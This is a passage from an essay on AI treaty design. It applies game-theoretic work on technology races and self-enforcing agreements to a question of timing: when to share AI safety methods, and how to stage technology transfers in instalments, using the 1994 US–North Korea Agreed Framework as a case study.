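The first two kinds of help are good candidates for sharing with everyone, permanently and unconditionally. The last two need more thought, because a state may use a technology sooner if it is safer.

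### When safer technology increases the danger

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model this temptation. Two states race to use a powerful new technology, and each can use it now or wait until it understands the technology better. A state's knowledge has three levels, and the technology is completely safe only at the third. A disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by an amount between 0 and 1, which Stafford and colleagues call enmity because it measures how much each state would hate to see the other win.

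In one of the paper's examples, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at the second level and the laggard is at the first. If a state's use of its best technology carries a 22% risk of disaster, both states can be expected to wait, at least in the least dangerous equilibrium. The laggard may still catch up, and both would then use a weaker, safer version. With the paper's other values, the overall chance of disaster is about 4%.

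Suppose safety research reduces the risk of each use from 22% to 15%. Both states then stop waiting and use the best technology they have, and the overall chance of a disaster rises to about 16%. Even if the research reduced the risk of each use to 7.5%, the overall chance would be about 8%, twice as high as before.

A small safety improvement can do harm only if the states would otherwise have held back from using the dangerous technology. When enmity is high, they may use their most powerful technology whatever the risk, and then any improvement in safety helps. Before sharing a safety method, a supplier should therefore ask whether the recipient is already using the dangerous technology. If it is, the supplier should probably share. If only fear of an accident holds the recipient back, a small improvement may lead it to take the risk, and the supplier would do better to wait until researchers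 can remove most of the danger.

General know-how brings a laggard closer to the leader, which can also make the race either safer or more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues compare the race to a run in which cheats can take a short cut. A runner who is hopelessly behind gives up, and one who is level with the leader has a fair chance without cheating. The dangerous runner is a little behind the leader and can win only by taking the short cut.

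Helping a laggard catch up reduces the danger if enmity is high and its existing technology is good enough to win with. If enmity is moderate or its technology is poor, the laggard would otherwise have stayed out of the race, and the help draws it in. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning.

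*The IAEA Solution* avoids this problem by assuming that the laggard stops research in return for knowledge and causes no accidents with what it receives. A treaty would need inspectors to ensure that the laggard stops research. The assumption about accidents is more doubtful, since a recipient might use a tested model in an untested way.

### Why the reward should come late

Once a supplier has decided to hand something over, it has to choose when. Economists have studied a similar problem in foreign investment, where a host government may seize what a company has built, as in the earlier copper mine example. *Foreign Direct Investment and the Risk of Expropriation* (Thomas and Worrall, 1990 working paper; revised version published 1994) reports that at least 1,535 firms in 76 developing countries had to give up ownership between 1960 and 1976.

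When no court can enforce the agreement between the host and the company, the host will leave the company alone only if future cooperation is worth more to it than what it could seize today. If both sides know which year will be the last, the host will seize everything in that year. The company expects this and will not invest for that year, which gives the host a reason to seize everything a year earlier. The same reasoning applies to each earlier year, so the agreement can survive only if it has no known end.

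Thomas and Worrall find that the company should invest little at first and more later, and that the host should also receive most of its share later. A host that is still waiting for most of its reward has more to lose, so the company can safely invest more. They cite evidence that chemical companies built their plants in stages, even when this made less engineering sense, so that they would have something new to offer when a government put pressure on them.

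*The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements* (Ray, 2002) shows that the same pattern appears in many other relationships where one party can break its current promise and the other can respond only by refusing to make another deal. In Ray's example of a lender and a borrower, the first loans are small and the borrower hands over almost everything it earns with them. The loans grow, and eventually the borrower gets the best terms the lender can offer without losing money. The prospect of those terms gives the borrower a reason to keep its promises in the early years.

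This early phase is longest when the lender has most of the bargaining power. If the borrower has all of it, the good terms start immediately. So a small country might accept a long wait for the best technology, while China would probably demand much of it at the start.

### A transfer in five instalments

Suppose a treaty promises a state technology worth 100. If the supplier delivers everything when the state signs, the state has nothing more to lose. The supplier could instead deliver five yearly instalments, either of 20 each or rising from 5 to 10, 15, 25 and 45.

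The table shows what a state would lose by cheating just after each instalment, with later instalments discounted as before.

| Instalments received | Equal: still to come | Equal: loss if deliveries stop at once | Equal: loss if inspectors need two years | Rising: loss if deliveries stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 61.9 | 27.7 | 68.9 |
| 2 | 60 | 48.8 | 14.6 | 66.6 |
| 3 | 40 | 34.2 | 0 | 59.0 |
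| 4 | 20 | 18.0 | 0 | 40.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a violation is worth 20 to the state, equal instalments deter it until the fourth has arrived, while rising instalments deter it until the fifth.

Instalments deter violations much less when detection is slow. If inspectors need two years to find a violation, the state receives two more instalments in the meantime, so after the third it can violate the treaty and still collect the remaining 40 before inspectors find out. The supplier should leave more time between instalments than inspectors need to find a violation, or at least inspect thoroughly before each one.

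Rising instalments are riskier for the recipient. Suppose it dismantles its AI programme in five steps, giving up something worth 16 each time, and takes each step just before an instalment is due. With equal instalments, what it has given up never exceeds what it has received by more than 16. With rising ones, it has given up 64 and received only 30 just before the fourth instalment, a gap of 34. Before the last instalment, it has nothing left to dismantle and is still owed 45, so the supplier may be tempted to keep the technology or demand something extra for it. A custodian could hold the last instalment if it can be stored without going out of date.

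### North Korea's reactors

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework, a staged agreement, in October 1994. North Korea froze a small reactor that produced plutonium, work on two larger reactors, and a plant for extracting plutonium. In return, the United States promised to arrange two modern power reactors, with a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. An international consortium led by the United States, South Korea and Japan was to build the reactors.

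The negotiators tied the most valuable deliveries to the most important concessions.

1. North Korea froze its plants at the start, and the oil deliveries began.
2. The consortium would build a large part of the first reactor, but without its key nuclear components.
3. North Korea would then let IAEA inspectors establish how much plutonium it had made in the past.
4. Only after that would the consortium deliver the key components, and North Korea would begin sending its used fuel abroad.
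5. North Korea would start dismantling its old plants when the first new reactor was complete, and finish when the second was.

The agreement never got past the second step. The consortium did not pour the first concrete for a reactor until August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of having a secret uranium enrichment programme and said it had admitted this, which North Korea denied. The consortium stopped delivering oil in November. Within weeks North Korea expelled the inspectors and began restarting its plants, and in January 2003 it announced it was leaving the NPT. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, a few months after the consortium had formally abandoned the reactors.

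Staging protected the suppliers from the worst outcome. They had spent about $1.5 billion on the reactors, but North Korea had received no key nuclear components. It kept the benefit of the oil it had burned and a partly built site it could not complete.

The agreement also stopped plutonium production for eight years. North Korea had agreed only to a pause, but the two larger reactors decayed so badly during the freeze that they never ran, and they could not easily be rebuilt. But North Korea kept about 8,000 used fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The rods were to leave the country only in the fourth step, so they were still there when the agreement collapsed.

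The reactors may have been too far in the future to be much of an incentive. At an annual discount factor of 0.9, a reactor due in nine years counts for 39% of its value. By 2002 nobody expected the first one before about 2008, and a five-year delay would have reduced its value in 1994 to 23%. North Korea also had reason to doubt that the reactors would ever come, since Congress disliked the agreement and the oil was often late. Defenders of the agreement blame these delays for its failure, while critics reply that North Korea started cheating in the late 1990s, when it was still receiving oil. Both may be right, because a government that doubts it will get its reward has more reason to prepare an alternative.

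The suppliers could immediately stop only the oil, and North Korea could restart its plutonium plants almost as fast. Stopping the oil was therefore a weak penalty for enrichment, and the United States lost the freeze on plutonium as a result. A treaty should ask for the most dangerous material or equipment early, and offer in return an early instalment of benefits large enough to make this acceptable.

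### After the last instalment

Every schedule in the table ends with zero deliveries remaining. Once the state has received everything, it can break the treaty without losing any further deliveries, and a supplier that expects this may refuse to send the last instalment. If the state expects that refusal, it has less reason to comply after the fourth instalment, and the agreement can unravel from the end, as Thomas and Worrall describe.

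One remedy is to exchange the last instalment for something the state cannot easily undo. North Korea was supposed to finish dismantling its old plants when the second new reactor was complete, so each side would have ended up with what it wanted. An AI treaty could require a state to break up a cluster of chips in front of inspectors, but this would not work for models or training methods.

The other remedy is to continue a service after the transfers end. North Korea would have needed imported fuel for its new reactors, and the suppliers could have withheld it. Similarly, a state that has received all five instalments may still use a hosted model worth 4 a year more than its substitute. Losing access immediately would leave it 40 worse off, more than the 20 it would gain by cheating. The promise of new model versions can also deter cheating, as long as models keep improving and neither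 side knows which version will be the last.

The supplier also needs to avoid using all its remaining leverage to punish the first offence. In 1963 the United States cut off aid to Ceylon (now Sri Lanka) for nationalising the property of American oil companies. Thomas and Worrall recount that the Ceylonese government then nationalised nearly all the other petroleum marketing facilities, since it had already lost the aid.
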